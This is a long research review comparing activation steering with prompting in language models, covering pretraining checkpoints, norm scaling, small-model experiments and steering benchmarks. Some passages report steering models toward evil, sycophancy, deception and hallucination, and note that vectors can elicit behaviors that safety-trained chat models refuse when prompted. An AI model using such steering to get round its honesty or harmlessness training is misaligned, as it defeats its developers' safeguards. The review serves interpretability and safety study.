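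The study repeated the main experiments on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. At its earliest public checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens (1.4% of its pretraining), the evil vector added 10.9 points and the impoliteness vector added 22.9. Sycophancy first passed the significance test at 630 billion tokens. Apertus was also easier than OLMo to steer toward humor. The replication makes it unlikely that early steering is peculiar to OLMo, but it can't confirm the 0.22% figure, because 210 billion tokens is about 17 times the token count at OLMo's onset.

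### One coefficient at two checkpoints

The coefficient was a raw number for Crystal but was scaled to the activations for OLMo, and an invented example shows how much this difference could matter. Suppose activations have a typical length (norm) of 50 at one checkpoint and 400 at another, and the steering vector has length 1 and is perpendicular to the activation.

| | Activation norm 50 | Activation norm 400 |
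|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient of 40: length of the push | 40 | 40 |
| Push as a share of the activation | 80% | 10% |
| Turn in the activation's direction | 39° | 6° |
| Norm-scaled coefficient of 0.5: length of the push | 25 | 200 |
| Turn in the activation's direction | 27° | 27° |

The blocks in most transformers rescale their input to a standard size before using it, so they respond mainly to the activation's direction. A turn of 39° may ruin the text at the first checkpoint, while a turn of 6° may leave it unchanged at the second. If the experimenter adds the vector at ten layers, as in the Crystal study, and the added vectors point the same way, their total length is 400. That is eight times the length of the original activation at the first checkpoint and equal to it at the second.

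A judge who rates only anger would give low scores to both gibberish and an unchanged polite reply. A checkpoint that produced either one would look unsteerable, even with a perfect vector.

Differences of this size are common between models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports average norms of about 35, 772 and 1,577 for its Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, and uses coefficients of up to 10, 400 and 1,000 to match. Norms also differ within a model. According to *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026), they grow about a hundredfold from the first layer to the last in a small Llama model, so the same raw coefficient has a different relative strength at each of ten layers.

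Norms also change during training. *Progressive Residual Warmup for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes rapid growth over the first 20,000 steps in 1.3-billion-parameter models. *Learnable Multipliers* (2026) reports that the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks keep growing late in training, and attributes this to the rescaling, which leaves the overall size of the residual stream arbitrary and free to drift. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that OLMo's norms varied most at the early checkpoints.

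Growing norms could even explain Crystal's late onset. Steering may have been too strong relative to the norms at early checkpoints, so that the anger vector started to work only once the norms had grown enough. The accuracy losses that steering caused at early checkpoints would fit this explanation. But the norms may hardly have changed, because the Crystal series begins after the period when they usually grow fastest.

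### A similar mistake across model sizes

The closest test of this problem compares models of different sizes instead of checkpoints. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters toward concepts such as Paris. When they used a raw coefficient, a fixed layer and a simple measure of success, the effect grew steadily with model size, so steerability seemed to emerge in larger models.

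Wu and colleagues then expressed the push as a fraction of the norm, chose the layer and strength for each model using one set of concepts, and scored steering on another. Steering now worked at every model size, and the trend was no longer significant (0.31 per doubling in size, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73), though the interval is also consistent with a moderate real increase. They found that fixing any one of the three choices (the units, the layer and strength, or the measure of success) was enough to remove the apparent trend.

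The Crystal study made much the same three choices: it used a raw coefficient, fixed layers and a relative scale of anger. Together, these choices can produce a convincing emergence curve from models that were all steerable. That doesn't prove the jump at 68% is an artifact, since training a model for longer is not the same as making it bigger.

Norm scaling is better but not neutral, because the natural difference between, say, angry and calm activations may be a large share of the norm in one model and a small share in another. Wu and colleagues found shares between 12% and 27% for their concepts, so a push of half the norm would be roughly two to four times the natural difference. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) rejects scaling by the full norm because the push would have been about seven times larger than any contrast in the data. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had the same problem with Apertus.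 Steering toward evil with a coefficient of 0.5 made the early checkpoints incoherent, so they used 0.2 up to 4.2 trillion tokens and 0.5 afterward, and joined the two series.

### Which difference explains the conflict?

The two studies differ in almost every choice an experimenter can make.

| | She and colleagues | Moskvoretskii and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Crystal, first tested after about 410 billion tokens | OLMo-3-7B, first tested after 4.2 billion tokens |
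| Concepts | Six emotions, including anger | Evil, sycophantic, impolite, humorous |
| Source of the vector | Last token of scenarios written by ChatGPT-4 | All tokens of the checkpoint's own filtered text |
| Calculation | First principal component | Difference of means |
| Place of the push | Top ten layers | One layer near the middle |
| Coefficient | Raw, 40 | 0.5 or 0.3 of the typical norm |
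| Fine-tuning before the test | Light, on dialogues | None |
| Judge's scale | 10 is the steered final chat model | 0 to 100, minus the unsteered score |

The choice of concepts seems the weakest explanation. Anger is hardly more sophisticated to write than evil or rudeness, and it is at least as common online. Both studies also found that concepts become steerable at different times, with sadness late in Crystal and humor late in OLMo. But the same label can cover different behaviors. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured how much more often OLMo-3 7B changed its answer when a user disagreed than it usually did. That figure rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps when instruction-style data entered the training mix near the end of pretraining, although the sycophancy vector had worked since the first few percent of pretraining.

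The method of extracting the vectors is a much better candidate explanation. The Crystal vectors were extracted without filtering out scenarios that the checkpoint had misread, while the OLMo vectors came only from text that a judge had accepted as showing the trait. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* cites earlier work in which the dataset used to extract a vector often explained its success better than the model did. Using principal components also risks losing the mean and reversing the vector's sign.

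But a slightly wrong direction probably wouldn't make steering fail. Moskvoretskii and colleagues built evil vectors from character descriptions, dialogues and stories, and the three had cosines below 0.5 with one another. Each still raised evil scores on prompts written in the other styles, though the dialogue vector's effect on stories was not statistically significant. If directions this different can work, the one found for Crystal at early checkpoints must have been far off, or the steering strength must have been wrong.

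Fine-tuning may matter more than it appears to. Before any fine-tuning, steering the finished OLMo base model with its own impoliteness vector made it 38.1 points ruder. After training on example dialogues, a newly extracted vector added only 2.5 points, which chance could explain. The researchers think the dialogues' polite tone caused the drop. Over the same stage, the effect of steering toward evil rose from 16.5 to 32.3. She and colleagues trained every Crystal checkpoint on assistant dialogues and then tried to make it angry, which is similar to steering OLMo toward impoliteness after fine-tuning. Their fine-tuning was far lighter, and equal suppression at every checkpoint wouldn't create a jump by itself, but it could make the early effects too small to notice.

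The last important difference is how large an effect has to be to count. Moskvoretskii and colleagues count any statistically significant effect, and a change of 10 points out of 100 was often enough. On a ten-point graph, that would be about one point. The scales don't convert exactly, but a vector as effective as OLMo's early evil vector might well have been recorded as having "no notable effect" on Crystal.

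My own ranking would be guesswork beyond this point, because no study has changed these choices one at a time across pretraining checkpoints.

 【The nearest follow-up, by Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, took sycophancy vectors only from base and final checkpoints.】

Crystal's checkpoints are public, so the most direct test would be to build anger vectors for them from filtered text, scale the push to the norm and leave out the fine-tuning. If the vectors could then control anger at the first checkpoint, the 68% figure would reflect the original method. If control still appeared only late, the cause would more likely be Crystal itself, perhaps its switch to code.

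## What do small models trained from scratch show about which comes first?

Small models are cheap enough to train repeatedly to find out which experimental choice matters, whereas nobody is likely to pretrain Crystal or OLMo a dozen times because each run costs too much. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) needed about 20 minutes on one graphics processor for a standard run, so they could repeat it from several random starting points and control everything the model saw. Their paper is an early statement of the idea that a model can have an ability before the usual way of asking for it works. They found that intervening inside the model worked before ordinary prompting did, which is the reverse of the order reported for Crystal.

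### Asking for a small blue circle

Park and colleagues trained diffusion models, which create an image by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. Each training image was 32 pixels square and contained one circle. The training set had 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles, but none of small blue circles. The prompt was a short list of numbers for color and size. A typical red was (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and a typical blue was (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), where the numbers are the amounts of red, green and blue light.

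Early in training, when asked for a small blue circle, the model produced something close to one of the familiar kinds, such as a small red circle. Later, its output shifted rather suddenly toward the right combination. To see what the model could do around the time of that shift, the researchers tried three ways of getting checkpoints to produce small blue circles.

The first was the ordinary prompt. The second, which they call overprompting, exaggerated the color, up to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95), and counted the best result from five strengths. The third changed the embedding h, the list of numbers into which a small module converts the prompt before the rest of the network uses it:

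h′ = h + α·h_blue − β·h_large

Here h_blue is the part of h that lies along a direction for blue, and h_large is the part along a direction for large. Suppose h = (2, 3), where the first number is the blue part and the second is the large part. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, h′ is (4, 1.5), so the blue part has doubled and the large part has halved. The researchers tried 16 combinations of α and β.

In some of the five runs, the ordinary prompt produced small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, but in the others it failed. Overprompting and the change to the embedding worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps, and nothing worked before that.

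Park and colleagues explain this with two phases of learning. In the first, the model learns to vary color and size independently, which gives it what they call a hidden capability. In the second, it learns to connect the ordinary prompt to that capability. They compare this to the distinction in cognitive science between competence and performance, as when a bilingual person speaks only one language all day but still knows the other.

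If they are right, much of the late learning should take place in the module that embeds the prompt. They tested this by moving the module from the final checkpoint into earlier ones. In some runs, but not others, the earlier checkpoints then drew small blue circles from the ordinary prompt, starting at about the time the other two methods began to work. In the main text, they say the test works when the final checkpoint responds to the ordinary prompt. That condition is fair, because a module that never learned the connection can't supply it. But in the appendix they conclude only that the two roles "might" be separate in some runs. This is weak support for the second phase, because there were only five runs and ordinary prompting failed in some of them.

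### An internal intervention or a better prompt?

The two methods that worked early are closely related, so it is not very surprising that they started to work at the same time. The researchers found the blue direction by embedding an exaggerated blue prompt, and they applied the intervention to the embedded prompt rather than to an activation deep in the network.

Overprompting is also a form of prompting, so if prompted capability means what the best available prompt can achieve, prompting and intervention both started working at 6,000 steps. Intervention was 2,000 steps earlier only when compared with the ordinary prompt. That prompt was also at a disadvantage, because it described a combination the model had never seen in training. A request for anger doesn't have this disadvantage, since a language model is trained on a great deal of angry text.

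The gap was larger in a test on photographs. Park and colleagues trained the same kind of model on CelebA, a collection of labeled celebrity portraits, but left out women wearing hats. Changing the embedding began to produce a woman in a hat at around 500,000 training steps, while the ordinary prompt never did so reliably in 2 million. They compared the intervention only with the ordinary prompt, so a stronger prompt might have closed this gap as well. Stronger prompting, or overprompting, did close the gap in another of their experiments, where they hid the color label from half the red triangles and then asked for a blue triangle. Overprompting succeeded every time after about 1,000 steps, while the ordinary prompt was still failing in three of five runs after 2,000.

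*Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh, 2025) followed this up using pictures of one colored shape partly covering another, with written captions. The experiments used fully trained models, so the results concern the size of the gap and not its timing. When the training data were balanced, prompting with a caption and adding a vector to the embedded caption each produced the right picture more than 90% of the time. Adding a vector at the network's bottleneck, its narrowest point, worked less well the more attributes the vector had to change. Whether the same model showed a control shortfall could therefore depend on where the experimenters intervened.

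They then removed every picture with a square in front. The caption could no longer produce one, but adding an optimized vector to the embedded caption worked more than half the time. The comparison is uneven because they optimized the vector on pictures of the target combination, while the caption was fixed. But the weights stayed frozen during the optimization, so the network must already have been able to draw the picture when given the right input.

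### Carrying a task in one vector

Transformers trained on regression problems show the opposite gap, where the prompt works well but the internal vector does worse. These experiments use in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. For example, given "hot → cold, up → down, big →", a language model can continue with "small" without being told to produce opposites.

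A task vector is an activation that encodes a task, so the model can perform it without the examples. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers from scratch and looked for such vectors. Their main task was linear regression, in which each prompt has a hidden set of weights w and every answer is y = w·x. If w = (2, −1), the examples might be (1, 0) with answer 2 and (0, 1) with answer −1, and the correct answer for a new input (3, 1) is 5. In the experiments, each input had six numbers and each prompt had up to 63 examples.

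To extract a task vector, they ran the model on a prompt of examples and recorded the activation at an answer token in one layer. They then gave the model a new prompt containing only a placeholder token and a new input, replaced the placeholder's activation in the same layer with the recorded one, and let the model finish its computation. Steering would add the vector to the activation instead of replacing it. The new prompt doesn't contain w, so any success has to come from the vector.

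In a three-layer model, the mean squared error with the vector was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for chance. The model still did better with the examples themselves. The result required 50 example prompts for each task. With only one, the vector did no better than chance, even though the model needs only one such prompt for in-context learning.

The vectors worked less well in deeper models, often falling to near chance at five or more layers, even though in-context learning still worked. Yang and colleagues suggest that a deeper model can approximate the regression solution without first storing a summary of the task, and that what it does store is spread over several layers. They also tried putting a separator token between each input and its answer, like the arrow in "hot → cold", but they found no encoding of the task there with any of their four extraction methods.

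They tested only finished models, so these results describe a control shortfall. They don't establish whether in-context learning or the task vector arrived first.

### Why one vector may not be enough

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that an injected task vector works like a single example, blended from all the examples in the original prompt. They derive this for transformers with a simplified, linear form of attention. Such a model estimates the rule that turns inputs into answers by adding up one term per example:

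W ∝ y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ

It then predicts Wx for a new input x. If a task vector replaces the examples, only one term is left, W ∝ y\*x\*ᵀ, so every prediction is a multiple of y\*.

This rules out most tasks that run in both directions, such as switching the case of a letter, where "a" becomes "A" and "A" becomes "a". W must satisfy Wx = y and Wy = x. Since both outputs are multiples of y\*, x and y must lie on one line, so y = kx for some number k. Applying W twice multiplies x by k² and must return x, so k is 1 or −1. Among such tasks, one vector can therefore handle only copying (y = x) or complete reversal (y = −x).

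Real language models aren't linear, but Dong and colleagues found the predicted pattern in Llama-7B with ten examples:

| Task | Accuracy with examples | Accuracy with a task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Uppercase to lowercase | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Switch to the other case | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Copy the letter | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Give the antonym | 0.83 | 0.73 |

With the vector for switching case, the model usually produced the right letter, but its choice of case was no better than chance. The researchers treat antonyms as the reversal that the theory allows, which is plausible but less exact than the algebra. Injecting a separate vector at every arrow helped only slightly. In Llama-13B, with four examples left in the prompt, it raised accuracy on two-way tasks from 70.4% to 72.5%.

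The theory is also relevant to the separator format. Dong and colleagues found task vectors at the arrow tokens of their linear transformers, where Yang and colleagues found none. The models differ in several ways, but the quality of the vectors may also help explain the different results. Those in the linear transformers performed about as well as one example. In a problem with six unknown weights, one example supplies only one equation, so a vector of that quality would be hard to distinguish from chance.

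Position within the prompt also matters in large models. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) could decode the task throughout a prompt in Google's Gemma 3 models but found reusable task vectors only at certain tokens.

### A case where everything arrives together

*Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on timing. It tracks a 12-layer transformer through training from five random starting points. The model was trained on regression problems whose inputs had 16 numbers. In each problem, only one of four fixed groups of four numbers affected the answer. A model that recognizes the group can solve the problem from 4 examples instead of 16.

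The error fell in sudden drops, and one group separated from the other three first. At that point its layer 5 activations formed their own cluster, while the other three groups shared one. Han and colleagues then replaced activations from one group with the average activation of another. Swaps between the two clusters raised the error sharply, but swaps within the shared cluster had little effect. By the end of training, all four groups had separate clusters, and any swap between groups raised the error.

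At about the same time in this model's training, the task became readable in the activations, the activations started to control the computation, and performance improved. The timing is approximate because the swaps are described at only two points in training. The swaps also mostly show that changing the activations disrupts the computation. Giving the model the correct group's average activation did lower the error, but only slightly at the earlier point and more noticeably at the end.

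Han and colleagues found an exception in the same paper. They trained a model on several families of regression problems, and it did well on three of them without forming separate clusters. They suspected that the model solves all three with one algorithm, and found that it used many of the same attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. If the model does use one algorithm, there is no choice of algorithm for a vector to control. A missing task vector therefore doesn't always mean that the model stores the task in an inconvenient form.

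### Training a model to be controllable

Ordinary training rewards the right answer but gives no reward for storing the task in a single place. Yang and colleagues added one. At each training step they measured two errors and minimized their sum:

loss = error with the examples + error with only the task vector

For the second term, they took the activation vector at a layer chosen in advance, inserted it into a prompt without examples, and compared the model's prediction with the correct answer. Training could then adjust the weights both to produce a better vector and to use it better.

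In eight-layer models, task vectors were almost useless after ordinary training. With the extra term in the training objective, they worked nearly as well as the examples if the chosen layer was in the middle of the network or later. In-context learning remained about as accurate as before. The models also coped better when the task changed partway through a prompt, though the regression model became less robust when the researchers tripled the size of the weights. Because changing the training objective largely removed the earlier shortfall, neither the network's size nor the task had made it inevitable.

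Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied a related idea to language models in *Steerable by Design*. They gave their models a second input, separate from the text. During pretraining, this input carried a partial list of the next passage's features, such as its topics. They took these features from another model's activations. The list contained information that the preceding text did not, so using it improved the model's predictions. When the trained model writes, it predicts its own list for each new passage, and an experimenter can blend in the features of a desired concept.

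The 3-billion-parameter model with the extra input expressed requested concepts more strongly than Pythia-2.8B, an open model of similar size, whether Pythia was prompted, steered with vectors or fine-tuned separately for each concept. Steering with the difference of means came close only at strengths where the quality of the text had collapsed. A better-controlled comparison used two models trained on the same data with the same recipe, one with the extra input (412 million parameters) and one without it (399 million). Steering again worked much better in the model with the extra input.

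The larger model gained this control but scored slightly lower than Pythia on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 35.0% against 38.6%. The researchers attribute the gap to repeating their training data nearly ten times. When Pythia received similar preparation through fine-tuning on examples of steered conversations, it followed requests in its prompt more strongly than the new model followed its control input. Because the new model learned to use that input from the start of training, the input resembles a specialized prompt more than a vector added to the residual stream of a model that wasn't trained to use it.

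### From small models to large ones

The circle experiments disprove the rule that an ordinary prompt always works before an internal intervention does. But small models are poor evidence of how often each order occurs, and even their clearest trends may reverse at scale. In Yang and colleagues' regression models, task vectors faded as layers were added and never appeared at a separator token. Yet earlier researchers found working task vectors at separator tokens in large pretrained models, which have many more layers. Yang and colleagues suspect the difference arises because a pretrained model has learned what a separator such as an arrow means, while a small regression model has not.

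Regression also requires a more precise vector than anger does. A regression vector has to carry six numbers, and an error in any of them makes the answer worse, while an anger vector only has to push the text in a general direction. So a shortfall in regression doesn't imply an equally large one for anger, and the 2,000-step lead in the circle experiments can't be converted into a share of a language model's pretraining.

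The design of the tests does carry over. If a vector from a late OLMo checkpoint worked in an early checkpoint that still failed when prompted, the early checkpoint would have a hidden capability of the kind Park and colleagues describe. Trying a range of stronger prompts on the same checkpoint would then show whether prompting could elicit the ability after all.

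## In a fully trained model, how does steering compare with prompting?

Control shortfall has been much easier to study than control lag because testing for it requires only a finished model, a prompt and a steering vector. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) was the first large comparison of steering and prompting on free-form text, with 500 concepts and the chat versions of Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Prompting outperformed steering by a wide margin. Later studies have tested more methods and more kinds of behavior, and the margin varies greatly with both.

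### The AxBench comparison

The task was to make the model include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answer to an ordinary instruction. For prompting, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept, and the researchers placed it before the instruction. For steering, they built vectors from 144 example replies per concept, half of which contained the concept. They tried 14 steering strengths on half of the test instructions, kept the best one for each concept and scored it on the other half.

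A judge model rated every reply 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

or zero if any rating is zero. A fluent reply that features the concept clearly but barely touches on the instruction scores 3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
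|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| Learned vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| Probe weights | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only small additions to the weights. ReFT-r1 trains only a steering vector, to make the example replies more likely. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has a direction that can be added to the activations to steer the model.

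Replies steered with a difference of means averaged 0.239. The lowest score above zero is 1, so at least three quarters of them scored zero, meaning they left out the concept, ignored the instruction or were barely readable. The closest equivalent to the method used on Crystal is the first principal component of activation differences, although AxBench formed its pairs at random. It averaged only 0.127. The probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts, with an AUC of 0.940, but adding its weights as a vector steered the model worse than almost every other method.

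Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features. They note that these labels are biased toward particular words and miss more abstract ideas. Most of the benchmark therefore tests whether a method can make a model mention something, which may be weak evidence of whether it can make a model angry.

### Counting more side effects

AxBench doesn't measure whether a vector that makes a model mention bridges also makes it worse at arithmetic or more willing to help with a crime. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a broader test called SteerScope, which uses the same two Gemma models and 500 concepts from the same list. It compares 23 methods, including 19 that change activations, two prompts and two forms of fine-tuning.

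SteerScope has 15 measures. One rates how strongly the reply expresses the concept, on the same scale of 0 to 2. Three cover how well a method works in other languages, with less training data, or with different training data. The other 11 cover side effects: relevance, fluency, general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, following formatting instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones. Yang and colleagues ran the tests that needed fewer resources on all 500 concepts and the others on 50.

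They combined the eleven into a composite by expressing each loss, relative to the unsteered model, as a share of that test's range and averaging:

composite = (1/11) × Σ (loss on test j / range of test j).

If relevance falls by 0.4 on its two-point scale, mathematics accuracy falls by 13 percentage points and nothing else changes, the composite is (0.20 + 0.13)/11 = 0.03. The composite can therefore be small despite a serious loss in one ability.

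No activation method, at either model size, expressed the concept more strongly than the main prompt without a worse composite. This closely matches the definition of a control shortfall, because steering that does no more damage than the prompt achieves at most what the prompt achieves. Yang and colleagues plot the prompt's composite but don't give its value, so the exact size of the shortfall is unclear. They do give detailed scores for 50 concepts. The table shows changes from the unmodified model, with each method at the strength that gave the best AxBench-style score.

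| Method | 2B: concept gained | 2B: relevance lost | 2B: overall gain | 9B: concept gained | 9B: relevance lost | 9B: overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| Simple prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.45 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 1.18 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
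| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

A-PSR, the strongest activation method, adds learned vectors in every layer and adjusts their strength at each token. Its training uses the same written prompts as the main prompting condition, so it is partly a way of copying a prompt into the activations. HyperSteer is a separate network that turns a description of a concept into a vector.

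On the AxBench score, A-PSR beat the main prompt at both sizes. But it also made replies less relevant, and its composite side effects were 0.11 in the smaller model and 0.12 in the larger one, an average loss of 11 or 12 percentage points per test. Someone who wanted the concept to appear as strongly as possible might prefer A-PSR, but a blunter prompt could also achieve this. In the larger model, a fixed instruction to include the concept even if it made no sense raised concept expression by 1.45, slightly more than A-PSR did, but reduced relevance more.

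The result could depend on giving all eleven side effects equal weight, so Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings. In more than 99.8% of them, at both model sizes, no other method beat the main prompt on both efficacy and side effects. When they concentrated the weight on a few tests, the figure fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. A user who cares about only one or two side effects might therefore find a steering method that beats the prompt on both efficacy and those side effects.

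SteerScope probably understates how well some methods work in the smaller model. It applied every single-layer method at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through Gemma-2-2B but only 48% of the way through Gemma-2-9B. In AxBench, the difference of means worked considerably better at layer 10 of the smaller model than at layer 20. A-PSR acts on all layers, so the choice of layer doesn't affect it.

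### General tendencies and exact wording

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering works better for loose targets than for precise ones. Its benchmark, SteerEval, covers personality, sentiment and language features at three levels of detail. For autonomy, the model only has to show an independent attitude at the first level, express it through self-directed choices at the second, and use the word "self-authored" at the third.

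There were eight targets at each level of each domain, with 70 training pairs per target. Xu and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and combined ratings for the target, instruction-following and fluency as in AxBench, but on a scale of 0 to 4. Averaging their scores over the models and domains gives:

| Method | General tendency | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
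| No intervention | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Difference of means | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS (learned vector) | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

Steering with a plain difference of means did almost as well as a plain prompt for general tendencies, but had almost no effect on exact wording. This probably explains part of the large gap between steering and prompting in AxBench, where many concepts are close to single words. It also suggests that anger is a favorable case for steering.

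The steering vectors had an advantage over the plain prompt because they drew on 70 pairs of examples. With just three pairs added, the prompt outperformed both vectors at every level. So steering's shortfall for general tendencies was small but probably real, at least for these two vectors.

Bas and Novak found a similar division among their 50 behaviors. Steering scored far below prompting when the model had to impersonate a public figure, but about the same for personality traits. For stock characters such as pirates and vegan advocates, steering scored 67.1 out of 100 and prompting scored 88.7. For misaligned behaviors such as deception, steering scored slightly higher than prompting, 71.3 to 69.4. They suggest that a vector can shift a disposition the model already has but can't supply facts. A Marie Curie vector may change the style of a reply without bringing in her work on radium.

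Formatting fits this explanation less well. Steering produced double spacing well, but it often made the model worse at writing in capital letters, even though that requires no knowledge of the outside world.

The steered hallucination score was more than 60 points above the prompted one. This gap could show how easily a vector brings out a dangerous behavior, as Bas and Novak argue. But a chat model may refuse to make things up when prompted to, and a low prompted score would then reflect its training to be honest or harmless. Prompting is therefore a weaker baseline for behaviors that developers have trained a model to avoid than for a pirate persona.

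The study has other weaknesses. Steered replies averaged 44.0 out of 100 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models, so replies with high trait scores often didn't answer the question asked. Bas and Novak steered only layer 15 of one model. Their results are also hard to reconcile. When they tested different steering strengths, stock characters peaked higher than personality traits, but in their final comparison personality traits scored well above stock characters. The pattern across categories is plausible given SteerEval, but the individual scores are less trustworthy.

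### How much steering can a model take?

One way to make steering practical is to decide in advance how much damage is acceptable. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) did this for seven behaviors, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each behavior, Raj computed a difference-of-means steering vector and chose the layer where it worked best. Raj then looked for the strength that had the largest effect while lowering scores by no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three tests of knowledge and common sense, and tested that setting on new questions.

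Steering each behavior up and down in four models gives 56 cases.

| Permitted loss | Cases with a usable strength | Cases that passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

To pass, a setting had to change the behavior and stay within the budget. Raj reports that 37.5%, 72.7% and 76.8% of the cases with a usable strength passed. The first figure is generous because it excludes the cases with no usable strength, which were the majority at the strictest budget. Only 16% of all 56 cases passed at that budget. Most failures came from lost ability. The behavioral effects were stable, with the probability of the intended answer rising by an average of 12.5 percentage points during selection and 12.4 on new questions.

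Whether a vector meets the strict 1-point budget depends partly on sample size, because Raj required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the budget. If steering changed one answer in ten but corrected as many as it spoiled, the true loss would be zero. But with 1,500 questions, the lower end of the interval would be about 1.5 points below zero, and the setting would fail. Some of the vectors that failed at 1 point may therefore have done no real harm.

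Steering also did damage that the three multiple-choice tests did not detect. At settings chosen for the 3-point budget, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 10.2 points on average. That estimate is rough because it comes from only 64 problems and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases.

The behavioral effects were also less dependable when the models wrote freely. On a judge's scale of 0 to 4, the sycophancy score was 2.29 without steering, 1.35 with downward steering, and 2.77 with upward steering. Downward steering reduced refusal from 2.62 to 2.25, but upward steering also reduced it slightly, to 2.51. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08.

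Raj did not test prompts, so these results don't measure how far steering falls short of prompting. They show how much a vector's apparent success can depend on the side effects allowed. A vector that has no usable strength at a 1-point budget for side effects may look successful in a study that doesn't measure them.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Averages can also hide failures on particular inputs. Suppose a vector changes a model's preference for the angry answer by +3, +2, +1, −0.5 and −1 on five questions. The average change is +0.9, but the vector lowered the preference on two questions. Tan and colleagues call such inputs anti-steerable. They tested 40 sets of multiple-choice questions and found that almost half of the inputs in several sets were anti-steerable.

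Some of the variation was unrelated to the behavior. The vectors could work better when the desired answer was labeled A rather than B, or "Yes" rather than "No", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the data used to build the vectors. Which label worked better differed between datasets, so no single correction would work for all of them.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff et al., 2025) repeated the measurement on 36 of these behaviors in Llama-2-7B. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all inputs, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. The paper also compared vectors built with seven prompt formats and found none clearly better than the others, so a badly worded extraction prompt is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals on datasets in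 which the individual activation differences pointed in similar directions.

These percentages make steering look worse than it would to a user, because an input counts as anti-steerable if the preference for the desired answer falls at all, even when the chosen answer stays the same. More importantly, neither study reports how often prompting lowers that preference on individual inputs. Prompts presumably fail on some of them too, so the results show that steering is unreliable, but not how much less reliable it is than prompting.

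Tan and colleagues found that steerability depended mostly on the dataset, since the same behaviors tended to be easy or hard to steer in both of their models. A much larger comparison suggests that the model also matters a good deal. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods, task vectors and function vectors, do the same job, but a function vector comes from the outputs of selected attention heads. The third, DoLa, adds no vector and is meant to make answers more factual by comparing the predictions of early and late layers.

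Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. *Steering off Course* calls all three methods "extremely brittle" and warns that even models with minor differences may behave very differently. This is compatible with Tan and colleagues' finding, because they had only two models and tested traits instead of tasks. Part of the difference between models may also come from where the experimenter intervenes. Raj's best layers were between 35% and 52% of the way through three of the models, but between 63% and 70% in Qwen2.5. A setting copied from one model to another could easily miss the best layers and make the second model look unsteerable.

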